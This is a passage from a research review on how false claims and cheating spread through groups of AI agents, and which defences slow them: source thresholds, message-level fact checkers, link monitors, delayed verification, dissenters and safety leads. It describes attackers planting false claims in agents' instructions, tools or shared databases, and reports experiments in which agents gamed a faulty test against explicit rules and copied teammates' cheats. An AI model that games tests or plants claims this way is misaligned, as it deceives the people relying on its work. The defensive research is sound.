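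Having honest agents answer first helps less if the agents share mistakes. If all the agents have the same signal on half the questions and independent signals on the rest, having five honest agents answer first reduces the share of wrong herds only from 27 to 22 percent. This method also doesn't necessarily slow a cascade. With independent signals, the first five answers are lopsided enough to start a herd immediately in 56 percent of groups. If the other agents all answer in the next round, takeover happens in that round. The herd forms at least as quickly but is more often right.

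### Requiring several sources

A stricter approach is to have agents accept a claim only after enough peers have confirmed it. Engineers who design gossip protocols use such a rule when some computers may be faulty or under an attacker's control. *Diffusion without false rumors* (Malkhi, Mansour and Reiter, 2003) describes a version in which a computer passes on an update only after hearing it from more computers than may be faulty. If at most f are faulty, f + 1 sources are enough.

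The rule works because honest members accept an update only after hearing it from f + 1 sources, and only f members are willing to invent one. No honest member can be the first to accept an invented update, so it never spreads. This is a threshold model in which the threshold is deliberately set just above the number of possible liars.

True updates have to meet the same requirement. Malkhi and colleagues assume that at least t honest members receive each update at the start, because an update that begins with fewer may never spread. Even an update with enough starting sources spreads slowly. Suppose that two of 100 agents know something true, each calls one random agent per round, and acceptance takes two sources. On average, it will take nine or ten rounds before another agent has heard from both and accepts it. If one source were enough, more than 90 percent of the group would know by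 then. In a shared chat, everyone hears both sources in the first round, so the main drawback there is that a true claim with only one witness is never accepted.

*Efficient update diffusion in Byzantine environments* (Malkhi, Rodeh and colleagues, 2001) allows an exception for members that hear an update directly from its source. That would help an agent that has made a discovery on its own, but it would also let in a lie from an agent that claims to have seen something nobody else did.

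Language-model agents also break the rule's most important condition, that honest members say nothing about an update until they have accepted it. An agent in a chat may repeat a claim to question it, summarise it or ask whether anyone can confirm it. If the next reader counts that message as a second source, one liar has met a threshold of two. Suppose each honest agent has a 10 percent chance of mentioning an attacker's claim in the first round. In a group of six, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one does. In a group of thirty, the chance is 95 percent, so adding agents makes a fixed threshold easier to defeat.

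Tracking where each claim originated would let agents count all these copies as one source. It would not help when agents separately make the same mistake. If three agents running the same model all misremember a fact, they would still count as three sources, because none is repeating another. To be safe, f would have to cover every agent that could be wrong at the same time, which could be all of them in a group that runs on a single model.

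## Whether independent verification slows a cascade

Requiring several sources fails when agents repeat one liar's claim or all make the same mistake. Independent verification avoids both problems by checking a claim against evidence from outside the group, such as a database, a document or the result of running code. In the transmission model of Xie and colleagues, a check can lower β by stopping a false claim before anyone reads it, or raise δ by getting agents that have adopted the claim to drop it.

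Relying on checks has practical drawbacks. The claim keeps spreading while a checker looks for evidence, every check takes time and tokens, and agents sometimes ignore the result. In the model of *Debunking Rumors in Networks* (2020), each person who hears a message chooses how much effort to put into verifying it. An AI agent instructed to save tokens may likewise choose to put in very little.

### Blocking a claim or correcting it later

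The table compares two kinds of check in the six-agent mesh from earlier, where one attacker repeats a false claim every round and β is 0.37. The first kind stops some of the false messages before delivery. The second makes half of the honest agents that have adopted the claim drop it each round. As before, the attacker counts toward takeover.

| Check | Honest agents with the claim after round 2 | Takeover | Honest agents with the claim in the long run |
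|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | Round 2 | 100% |
| Blocks 50% of false messages | 42% | Round 4 | 100% |
| Blocks 90% of false messages | 8% | Round 16 | 100% |
| Corrects 50% of adopters each round | 59% | Never | 61% |

Blocking messages that carry a false claim slows its spread, but a filter that misses some of them only delays an attacker who keeps sending them. Correcting the claim slows the spread less than blocking does in the first two rounds, but it keeps the claim from becoming dominant.

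Even perfect correction can fail to stop a claim that enters only once, because an agent can pass it on before being corrected. In this mesh, one adopter passes the claim to an average of 1.85 other agents in the first round, so if the original adopter then dropped it, more agents would hold the claim than at the start. The growth condition gives the same result, because βρ(A) is 1.85 and δ can't exceed 1.

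This result is somewhat pessimistic because corrected agents in the model can adopt the claim again. *Network segregation in a model of misinformation and fact checking* (2016) describes a model in which people who have verified a hoax spread the correction instead. In that model, the hoax disappears if people verify it often enough.

### A checker on every message

Xie and colleagues built software that intercepts every message between agents. It uses GPT-4o-mini to split each message into single statements, then compares each one with a record of statements it has already confirmed. It releases statements that the record supports and blocks those that the record contradicts.

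The software has three modes for statements that the record neither supports nor contradicts. Speed mode tags them as uncertain and forwards them. Balanced mode checks those that come from influential agents, such as a hub, and Strict mode checks all of them. These checks use GPT-4o-mini and a knowledge base that the researchers built. When the software blocks a statement, it returns the message to the sender with the contrary evidence and a request for a new version. If the sender keeps repeating the statement, the software eventually removes it and delivers the rest of the message.

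The researchers attacked teams in three frameworks with false claims presented as bare statements, company policy or urgent security advice. The table shows averages over these settings. A run counts as safe if it produced a usable final product without the false claim.

| Defence | Runs without the claim in the final product | Safe runs | Tokens per safe run | Seconds per safe run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
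| Self-reflection | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Speed mode | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Balanced mode | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Strict mode | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Control-flow guard | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |

In self-reflection, each agent reviews its own message before sending it, without outside evidence. AGrail inspects whole messages and replaces unsafe ones with a placeholder, while the control-flow guard restricts which agent may act next. AGrail and the control-flow guard both kept the claim out of most final products, but teams using them rarely produced anything usable. Blocking single statements left the rest of the work intact.

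The token figures cover only safe runs, so they understate how many tokens self-reflection used per safe result. If failed runs used about as many tokens as safe ones, self-reflection used roughly 40,000 tokens per safe result, compared with 24,000 for Speed mode and 62,000 for Strict mode.

Xie and colleagues also removed parts of the Strict defence to see which ones mattered. When the software detected false statements but didn't block them, only 3.1 percent of runs ended without the claim, hardly more than the 2.2 percent with no defence. These runs used almost 35,000 tokens each, compared with about 7,400 without a defence.

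### Did the defence slow the spread or contain it?

In all three topologies, coverage levelled off earlier with the defence than without it. The researchers don't report takeover times, but they fitted their transmission model to two of the frameworks.

| Framework | Mode | β | δ | Final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | No defence | 0.42 | 0.08 | 80% |
| LangGraph | Speed | 0.07 | 0 | 18% |
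| LangGraph | Strict | 0.04 | 0 | 4% |
| AutoGen | No defence | 0.26 | 0.10 | 76% |
| AutoGen | Speed | 0.05 | 0 | 17% |
| AutoGen | Strict | 0.05 | 0 | 8% |

The researchers designed the defence to lower β and raise δ, but the fitted δ fell to zero. The defence therefore seems to have worked by keeping the claim from agents, with no sign that it helped adopters recover. However, δ is hard to estimate when few agents adopt the claim.

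Taken literally, these values describe a slower cascade, but coverage that levels off early looks more like containment. The growth condition still holds in every row, and in AutoGen the early doubling time rises from about 1.3 rounds to 5, so the values imply that the claim would take over in a long enough task. One likely reason for the mismatch is that the software can block every repetition of a claim it has recognised, whereas in the model each repetition has a new chance of getting through.

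If the software confirmed something false, the same record would lead it to let every repetition through and block the truth as a contradiction. In a test on statements from real logs, the small model that compares statements with the record wrongly treated 2.3 percent of unsupported statements as supported, compared with 20.5 percent for GPT-4o-mini. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes this kind of failure in a group of agents searching for mathematical proofs, where the verifier's errors entered the shared memory without any attacker.

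The researchers also built the checker's knowledge base themselves, so the trial shows what checking can achieve when the right evidence is available. Even under these favourable conditions, 23 percent of LangGraph runs with claims framed as security advice ended with the claim in the final product, whichever mode the software used.

### Repeated corrections on a few links

*Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification of Misinformation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Mi and colleagues, 2026) tests ARGUS, a system that monitors only some of the links between agents. ARGUS starts with links that lie on many of the shortest paths through the group. It estimates what the attacker wants the agents to conclude, and in the next round moves to the links whose messages most closely match that goal. On each monitored link, it corrects statements that conflict with its own language model's knowledge.

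The researchers planted false arguments in an agent's instructions, its tools or a shared database, and a judge model scored from 0 to 10 how closely the final answer matched the attacker's goal. The attacks raised the average score from 1.28 to 4.71. ARGUS reduced that score by 28.17 percent on average and improved task success by 10.33 percent. These appear to be relative changes, because the average score across the four models fell from about 4.7 to 3.4, and the share of tasks completed rose from about 71 to 78 percent.

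ARGUS also changed the direction of the spread, so that the score fell steadily over five rounds instead of rising steadily. Most of this effect depended on repeated correction. When Li, Mi and colleagues removed that feature, the average score was about 4.4, not much better than with no defence.

Giving ARGUS the true answers lowered the score only from about 3.4 to 3.2. The planted claims contradicted things that language models generally know, so outside evidence may matter more when ARGUS has no such knowledge to draw on, as with a false notice about a company's data migration.

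### When a correction arrives late

A correction based on an old version of a discussion can push the group too far. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, whose September revision withdrew some earlier conclusions, analyses this with a simple model. Let e(t) be the group's error at round t, for example how far its estimate of a cost lies above or below the true cost. Suppose discussion alone does not reduce the error, but a checker subtracts a fraction g of the error it saw d rounds earlier:

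$$e(t+1) = e(t) - g\,e(t-d)$$

Without a delay, g = 1 removes the whole error in one round, and any positive value below 2 removes it eventually. With a delay of at least one round, the error disappears only if g is positive and less than

$$g_{\max} = 2\sin\frac{\pi}{4d+2}$$

This limit is 1 for a delay of one round, 0.62 for two and 0.45 for three. Above the limit, the group swings from one side of the truth to the other, and the swings grow. The table shows a group with a two-round delay that starts from a constant error of 1.

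| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.23 | −0.26 | −0.23 | −0.16 |
| g = 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −1.40 | −1.56 | −1.08 | 0.04 | 1.29 | 2.15 |

At g = 0.8, the checker keeps lowering an estimate that is already too low, because it is still reacting to rounds in which the estimate was too high.

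The formula applies when discussion hardly reduces the error. If agents with good evidence already pull the others towards the truth, the checker can safely be stronger. With a two-round delay, for example, the limit on its strength rises from 0.62 to 0.78 if discussion alone halves the error each round.

Delay does more harm when an attacker adds error every round. If the attacker adds 0.1 each round and discussion doesn't reduce the error, a stable group settles at an error of 0.1/g, where g is the strength of the checker's correction. With a one-round delay, the checker can bring the error close to 0.1. With a three-round delay, the error stays above 0.22, because a correction strong enough to lower it further would make the group unstable.

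Itkin's factual experiments do not establish this effect in real debates. Groups of agents answered 400 questions while a verifier commented either on their latest answers or on answers from five rounds earlier. The agents declined to answer so often that the results don't show whether the delay made their swings between right and wrong larger or smaller. The delay barely changed the share of wrong answers. On one set of questions, the share was 11.8 percent without the delay and 11.1 percent with it, and on the other it was 7.8 percent in both cases. These figures cover only the second half of each debate, so they don't show whether checking answers without delay slowed the initial spread of wrong ones.

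A separate experiment did produce the predicted swings. At a correction strength of 0.5, estimates crossed from one side of the truth to the other in 58 to 100 percent of runs with a five-round delay, depending on the AI model, and in at most 4 percent of runs without a delay. But a program calculated the corrections from the true answers, and the agents were told to follow them. The experiment therefore shows that agents can carry out the rule used to predict the swings, but it doesn't show that they follow this rule when they check facts.

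### Where to put a few checkers

Itkin also proposes a method for placing a limited number of checkers. It adds them one at a time, always choosing the position that most reduces a measure of how far random errors would build up in the group. The total reduction is guaranteed to be at least 63 percent of the largest possible.

In an example with three groups of five agents joined in a chain, eight checkers placed this way cut the measure from 9.1 to 2.3. Random placement cut it to 2.5, and choosing the agents with the most links as checkers cut it to 2.9. The first three checkers went to three different groups, which suggests that spreading checkers out helps. Itkin has not tested the method with language models.

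In a star network, however, the hub is the obvious agent to check first. When Xie and colleagues switched from Speed mode to Balanced mode in LangGraph, adding checks on the hub, the share of runs protected against claims framed as company policy rose from 58 to 86 percent. Checking every agent brought no further improvement.

### A verdict after others have seen the act

The most detailed evidence on late verdicts concerns cheating rather than false beliefs. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, a total that counts each agent once per round. Every agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The rules forbade tailoring code to the tests and required agents to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass.

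In the team experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code. The record usually marked code as accepted if it passed the tests and rejected if it didn't, so the automatic check rewarded cheating.

Most experiments used the model gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7 percent of the time when working alone. In teams, 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling agents that code would be accepted if it passed the tests. Of 68 agents who read that sentence while working alone, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and had not read it.

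Agents usually cheated after seeing a single accepted cheat by a teammate in the record. Of those that saw at least one, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

| Accepted cheats in the record | gpt-5.6-luna | gpt-4.1 | gpt-5.6-terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| 1 | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| 3 | 100% | 94% | 68% |

The first exposure had by far the largest effect, as in the one-contact view. But if each exposure acted independently, three exposures would have brought gpt-5.6-terra to about 89 percent, not 68. Some agents seem to have been unwilling to cheat no matter how many examples they saw.

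Vaid then kept the cheat the same but changed the verdict. When Vaid added a line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent. Most agents also copied the cheat when the record showed it as rejected from the start.

In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and decided whether to approve it. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34 percent) that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. We can't attribute all of these cases to exposure, because in other experiments with the same model, between 0 and 44 percent of agents cheated without seeing an example, depending on the experiment.

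A late verdict might work better against false beliefs than against cheats, because a rejected cheat can still spread by showing other agents how to pass the test, while a rejected false claim has no such use. Vaid did not test whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the copying, which would be the most direct way to separate the effect of the verdict from the effect of seeing the cheat.

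Warnings from honest agents also worked best before the system had accepted the cheat. After the same warning in the team chat, 20 percent of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, and 82 percent did when the record marked it as accepted. In a separate test without labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two. A note placed above an honest agent's code in the record had almost no effect.

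Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new task in the same conversation. On a second problem with an empty record, 70 percent of them cheated, compared with 32 percent of agents that had earlier seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 percent if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32 percent if it had seen an empty record. Replacing exposed agents may therefore remove most of this effect.

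Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest code. On one problem, the cheating rate was 11 percent in the first round after exposure and 30 percent three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, the rate in that later round was 12 percent.

Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, while the rest cheated 2 percent of the time. Copying may not explain the whole difference, because in another experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail raised cheating from 0 to 14 percent. On a second problem, agents made 3,055 submissions without cheating, so the task mattered at least as much as the network. In networks with random links, 34 percent of agents cheated, compared with 26 percent in clustered ones, but there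 were so few networks that the difference could be due to chance.

Every OpenAI model and both open models cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see one. Vaid notes that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 in another study, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

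### Evidence, timing and the power to block

An effective check needs evidence that the group doesn't already share. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, concludes that discussion among models with the same assumptions and weaknesses is a weaker check than running code or doing a physical test. A second model is most useful as a checker when it can look something up. The outside evidence must also be right. In Vaid's experiments, the faulty test came from outside the group and approved exactly the wrong code.

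The check should also come before other agents see the claim, but an early check still needs to be specific. Becker and colleagues found that a one-sentence warning about unreliable information recovered up to 18 percentage points of accuracy when agents voted, with no significant downside when the information was true. But Yu and colleagues found that specific corrections made after the false claim had spread worked better than general precautions taken from the start. A specific check before delivery would combine the two advantages.

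Finally, a check's result has to change what happens next. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using criticism on 4,181 competition mathematics problems. In one, a reviewer sent comments to the agent writing the solution. In the other, three agents discussed a shared solution and all had to approve it before submission.

| Measure | Separate reviewer | Shared approval |
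|---|---|---|
| Warnings that pointed to a real error | 86% | 64% |
| Useful criticism that changed the next answer | 34% | 94% |
| Problems solved | 85% | 89% |

The separate reviewer was right more often, but the solver usually kept its answer. Requiring the solver to acknowledge the criticism made the final results worse, while putting the criticism into its working context helped somewhat. The two designs also differ in other ways, including how much the agents discuss, so the power to withhold approval may not explain the whole gap.

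A checker with that power can also block true claims. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a reviewer wrongly rejected 35 percent of its own correct answers. Suppose a checker blocks true claims at that rate and blocks 90 percent of false ones. If 5 percent of all claims are false, then 88 percent of the claims it blocks are true. Speed mode in Xie and colleagues' trial may limit this damage, because it blocks only claims that confirmed evidence contradicts and marks the rest as uncertain. It kept the false claim out of 89 percent of final products, only five points fewer than checking everything.

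## Whether dissenters slow a cascade

Checking claims takes outside evidence, which a group may not have. It is easier to set up a dissent role, in which one agent has the job of disagreeing with the others or challenging their claims. Experiments with people make this look promising, because a single ally often enables someone to disagree with a unanimous majority. Among language models, a dissenter helps somewhat if it gives the right answer, but hardly at all if it merely contradicts the majority.

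### Which dissenters free people from a majority

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes an experiment in which groups of seven to nine students judged which of three lines was as long as a fourth. All but one of the students in each group were secretly working with the experimenter, and they gave the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 trials. People working alone make mistakes on this task less than 1 percent of the time. On those 12 trials, the remaining students accepted the wrong answer 36.8 percent of the time, although about a quarter of them never did.

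Asch also varied the number of opponents.

| Opponents | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 3.6% | 13.6% | 31.8% | 35.1% | 37.1% | 31.2% |

The rate rose much faster than it would have if each opponent had an independent effect, then levelled off, as in a threshold model. Based on the rate for one opponent, independent effects would have produced about 7 percent for two and 10 percent for three.

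When one other person gave the correct answers, the students made only a quarter as many errors. Asch then tried dissenters who gave a different wrong answer from the majority. A dissenter who was closer to the truth than the majority reduced its influence by about a third. One who was further from the truth reduced it even more, and errors fell to 9 percent. Asch concluded that dissent in itself makes people more independent.

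In a 1969 experiment by Vernon Allen and John Levine, a partner who shared the person's own answer reduced conformity on every type of question, while a dissenter with a more extreme answer reduced it on only some types, according to *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026).

A partner who gives in to the majority can undo the benefit of having one. In one of Asch's variations, a partner answered correctly for six trials, during which 18 of 27 students never went along with the majority. When the partner then joined the majority, the students gave in about as often as people who had never had a partner. Errors rose less when the partner left the room instead.

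The dissenter's sincerity also seems to matter. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared people who sincerely held a minority view with devil's advocates, who argue against a position because that is their role. Sincere dissent led to more and better solutions, whether or not people knew the devil's advocate's real opinion. An earlier study had found that devil's advocates mainly prompted people to think of more support for their original view. These results don't show how well people resist a false claim, but they suggest that sincere disagreement is hard to imitate.

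Devil's advocates sometimes help. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009), groups of three divided money between two options over several decisions. Appointing a devil's advocate made groups less likely to persist with a losing option if their members had started with different preferences. The role may work by bringing out disagreement that already exists. If so, it would help little in a group made up of copies of the same AI model.

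### A correct dissenter and a devil's advocate among models

Hussain and Nielbo ran a version of Asch's experiment on 23 open-weight models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. The questions came from MMLU (multiple choice across 57 subjects), GPQA (difficult multiple-choice science) and SimpleQA (short facts). Each model first answered alone, then saw the question again with scripted answers from other AI assistants. The table shows how often a model gave up a correct answer for the wrong one its peers had given.

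| Peers' answers | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Three wrong, one correct | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four wrong | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Four wrong, all "absolutely certain" | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| Four wrong, all with a one-line reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

Replacing one of four wrong peers with a correct one reduced conformity by a third on MMLU and by less on the other two datasets. In Asch's experiment, a correct partner reduced conformity by three-quarters.

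The reduction apparently came from hearing the right answer from a peer, rather than from having three peers give the same wrong answer instead of four. When the fourth peer was a devil's advocate that gave a different wrong answer, little changed. On MMLU, models kept 1.5 percentage points more of their correct answers overall, which could be due to chance, and most of the 23 models kept fewer. Developers can't assign an agent to give the right answer unless they already know it, and an agent that always disagrees will be wrong whenever the group is right.

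The first wrong peer also had more influence than in Asch's experiment. If each peer had an independent 11.2 percent chance of changing a model's answer on MMLU, four peers would change 38 percent of answers. The measured figure was 22.8 percent, so later peers added less influence than the first, the reverse of what a threshold model predicts. This doesn't prove that the first peer matters most for every agent, because the same average would result if models found some answers easy to defend and others hard.

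Models were less likely to follow peers that claimed to be absolutely certain, so telling a dissenter to sound confident could backfire. A model's size did not predict how often it conformed, but more accurate models tended to conform less on the multiple-choice questions. With four wrong peers on MMLU, conformity rates ranged from 1.8 to 83.7 percent across models.

Some of the correct answers that models gave up were probably lucky guesses. To reduce this problem, Hussain and Nielbo looked only at answers that a model had kept against one wrong peer. Four wrong peers still reversed 14.7 percent of these on MMLU and 34.4 percent on GPQA.

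### What an agent loses by standing firm

An agent that ignored its peers would not pick up false beliefs from them but would also learn nothing from them, so Hussain and Nielbo measured two rates. Resistance is the share of correct answers that a model keeps when its peers all give the same wrong answer. Receptivity is the share of wrong answers that it corrects when its peers all give the correct answer.

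They tested the devil's advocate and four instructions for making models more independent:

- Question Distillation tells the model to focus on the question and the facts, and to ignore how others framed their answers.
- Empowered Persona describes the model as a confident, independent expert that doesn't defer to others just because they agree.
- Reflection asks the model to reconsider the question on its merits.
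- Anchored Reconsideration tells the model to change its answer only if it can identify a specific reason.

The table shows the changes on MMLU in percentage points. The last column gives a break-even point calculated from them, which is how often the group has to be wrong before the remedy improves the agent's accuracy. This calculation covers only cases in which a unanimous group contradicts the agent and one side is right.

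| Remedy | Resistance | Receptivity | Group must be wrong in at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | +1.5 | −3.7 | 71% of cases |
| Question Distillation | +5.1 | −5.8 | 53% |
| Empowered Persona | +4.5 | −9.5 | 68% |
| Reflection | +7.9 | −15.3 | 66% |
| Anchored Reconsideration | +4.9 | −10.7 | 69% |

All four instructions reliably increased Resistance and reduced Receptivity. When Hussain and Nielbo plotted one rate against the other, the five remedies and the case without a remedy lay close to a single downward line. On MMLU, Receptivity fell by about two points for each point that Resistance rose. They found the same kind of trade-off on GPQA and SimpleQA, and in almost every individual model. They had designed Anchored Reconsideration to avoid the trade-off, but it fell on the line too.

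In an honest group, these remedies could easily do more harm than good. Suppose five agents answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 70 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When four agree and the fifth disagrees, the four are wrong only about 7 percent of the time. The remedies make more sense if an attacker controls most of what an agent reads, or if the other agents share the same mistakes. The tradeoff was also less severe on SimpleQA, where Reflection raised Resistance by 10.0 points and lowered Receptivity by 8.0.

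### Why an instruction can't tell a right crowd from a wrong one

Suppose an agent is sure of 70 percent of its right answers and 40 percent of its wrong ones, and whenever it is unsure it gives in to four peers who all disagree with it. It then keeps 70 percent of its right answers when the peers are wrong (its Resistance) and gives up 60 percent of its wrong answers when they are right (its Receptivity). If an instruction to stand firm makes it keep half of the answers it is unsure about, Resistance rises to 85 percent but Receptivity falls to 30 percent. The agent can't stand firm only when the peers are wrong, because their agreement looks the same to it whether they are right or wrong.

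To improve on both measures, the agent must get better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, and working through the problem can help it do so. If it is then sure of 80 percent of its right answers and only 30 percent of its wrong ones, Resistance rises to 80 percent and Receptivity to 70 percent.

Hussain and Nielbo found this effect when they told models to reason step by step before answering, but only on some questions. They split the MMLU subjects into 20 where a model can usually derive the answer, such as mathematics and formal logic, and 37 where it mostly depends on recall.

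| Questions | Change in Resistance | Change in Receptivity |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, answers a model can derive | +7.2 | +9.6 |
| MMLU, recall | +0.9 | −1.3 |
| GPQA | +4.7 | −10.0 |
| SimpleQA | +5.9 | −7.3 |

GPQA questions can often be worked out by reasoning too, but these models averaged only 36.9 percent on them, and a wrong derivation doesn't help a model judge whether the group is right. Reasoning would probably help more capable models on a wider range of questions.

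The researchers divided the subjects after seeing how results differed between datasets, which makes the finding less certain. A rater who knew nothing about the study classified 56 of the 57 subjects the same way, so the division was at least consistent. The gain in Receptivity is also imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from 0.4 to 19.2 points. Hussain and Nielbo expect a search or another tool to work better than reasoning, because a tool's result doesn't depend on the model completing a derivation, but they haven't tested this.

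### From a single answer to a running group

These experiments don't measure takeover time. The peers were scripted, and each model answered only once after reading the peers' answers, so no model could reply to a dissenter or pass on a changed answer.

The transmission model gives a rough idea of what such a remedy might do over several rounds. If one attacker repeats a false claim in the six-agent mesh from earlier, and β is 0.112, the rate at which one wrong peer reversed correct answers on MMLU, takeover comes in round 6. With Reflection, models lost 17.2 percent of their correct answers instead of 25.1 percent. If Reflection reduced β in the same proportion, takeover would come in round 8. A true correction would probably spread more slowly too, since Reflection reduced Receptivity by about a quarter. But in the model, every agent has a fresh chance of adopting the claim in each round,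 which may not be true of real agents.

*Interruptible Multi-Agent Debate* (Kimura, Fukuda and colleagues, 2026) tested dissent in a running discussion. Three Llama 3.1 8B agents debated 1,000 MMLU questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. The researchers chose whether one or two of the agents started with a wrong answer. Each debate ended after about 500 tokens, and a majority vote decided the result.

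The experiment compared three ways of taking turns. In the first, the agents spoke in a fixed order, starting with one that was wrong. In the second, each agent rated how urgently it needed to speak, and the agent with the highest rating went next. In the third, speakers revealed their messages one sentence at a time, and another agent could interrupt after any sentence, in which case the rest of the message was discarded. Agents were instructed to rate their need to speak as urgent if they could correct an error or disagreed with the apparent majority.

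| Starting answers | Fixed order | Most urgent speaker next | With interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two wrong, one right | 37.2% | 43.7% | 49.5% |
| One wrong, two right | 68.7% | 73.8% | 79.2% |

Interruptions helped a correct minority win without making a correct majority easier to mislead. They raised accuracy by more than five points in both cases, compared with debates in which agents could choose when to speak but not interrupt. These results are more encouraging than Hussain and Nielbo's, perhaps because dissenters could answer a specific statement before a longer argument built on it.

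When two agents started with the right answer, an immediate vote would have been right every time, but even the best debate still lost about a fifth of those correct decisions. But if the two starting positions were equally common, an immediate vote would be right 50 percent of the time and a debate with interruptions about 64 percent.

Kimura and colleagues also recorded the agents' answers during the discussion. When the speaking order was fixed and two agents were initially right, their accuracy fell from 100 to about 60 percent within the first 200 tokens, then partly recovered. With interruptions, it stayed close to 90 percent. This is direct evidence that dissent can limit the early spread of an error, but it comes only from groups of three small models.

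When two agents had started out wrong, interruptions by agents with the right answer were most useful early on. After about 300 tokens, an interruption was more likely to mislead another agent if the interrupter was wrong than to correct one if the interrupter was right. This may be because late interruptions leave too little room for a reply.

### Giving one agent responsibility and authority

Dissenters can slow a cascade only if they speak up, and neither the honest agents in Huang and colleagues' chats nor the reviewers in Xie and colleagues' software teams did so reliably. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem, in which every agent does its own part of a task and none takes responsibility for whether the whole result is safe.

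In the main experiment, a project manager and eight programmers, all using the same Claude model, built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep costs below a limit, but it could not do both. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases the program caught. Teams using Mythos Preview scored about 59 percentage points lower than a single agent using the same model. With two less capable models, the gaps were only 1 and 5 points.

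Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were supposed to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer to take personal responsibility for the whole system did not reliably close it either. The table shows how much other arrangements improved on an ordinary team, as an estimated average across the models tested.

| Arrangement | Additional sepsis cases caught |
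|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 points, possibly due to chance |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 points |
| Safety lead | 26.4 points |
| Specification and safety lead | 31.8 points |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 points |

The safety lead was one of the programmers, and was responsible for the finished system and allowed to change any file. The manager wrote the specification and gave it to everyone before dividing up the work. Only the combination reliably made teams perform as well as a single agent.

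The safety lead and the specification seem to work in different ways. Teams with a safety lead were more likely to test the complete program, notice patients it would harm and try to fix it. These steps accounted for about 76 percent of the lead's estimated benefit but only 6 percent of the specification's. The specification probably made the programmers more cautious in their own parts of the work.

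In a second task, teams built a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation while attracting readers. The combination was again the most reliable arrangement, although teams using it with Claude Opus 4.6 still scored 8 points below a single agent. When teams wrote business proposals with Claude Opus 4.1, an independent ethics lead alone raised the ethics score above a single agent's.

Srinivasan and colleagues measured the safety of finished work, so their results don't show that a safety lead slows the spread of a false belief. A program can also catch more sepsis cases by treating more patients, so the higher scores needn't mean that the teams made better judgments. But unlike a devil's advocate, the safety lead could get new evidence by running the program and could act on what it found. Authority may not always be necessary, since in Vaid's experiments one warning from an honest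 agent greatly reduced cheating when the record hadn't labelled the cheat as accepted.

### Stubborn minorities

In Asch's conformity experiments, students were most independent when their ally didn't waver, which suggests that a dissenting agent would slow a cascade more if it couldn't be persuaded. But an attacker can also use an agent that can't be persuaded to overturn what a group already believes.

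Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, showed how a few stubborn agents can change a group's convention. They paired agents at random and had each choose a name. Both agents gained 100 points if their names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents remembered only their last few interactions and did not know that they belonged to a larger group. With three of the four models, groups of 24 agents reached a common name by round 15, with each agent averaging two interactions per round.

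The researchers then started groups that all used the same name and added committed agents, which always used a different one. Once there were enough committed agents, everyone else switched. With fewer, the group ended up using a mixture of both names. The share needed ranged from 2 percent, a single agent in a group of 48, to 67 percent. It depended on the model and on the names, because each model abandoned some names more readily than others. Groups using Llama 3.1 70B even dropped one name without any committed agents.

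Neither name was right or wrong, so these agents had no evidence to help them resist. A group might defend a true belief more strongly. But the result shows that stubborn agents can win without a better argument, and an agent behaves the same way whether it always insists on the truth or a lie.

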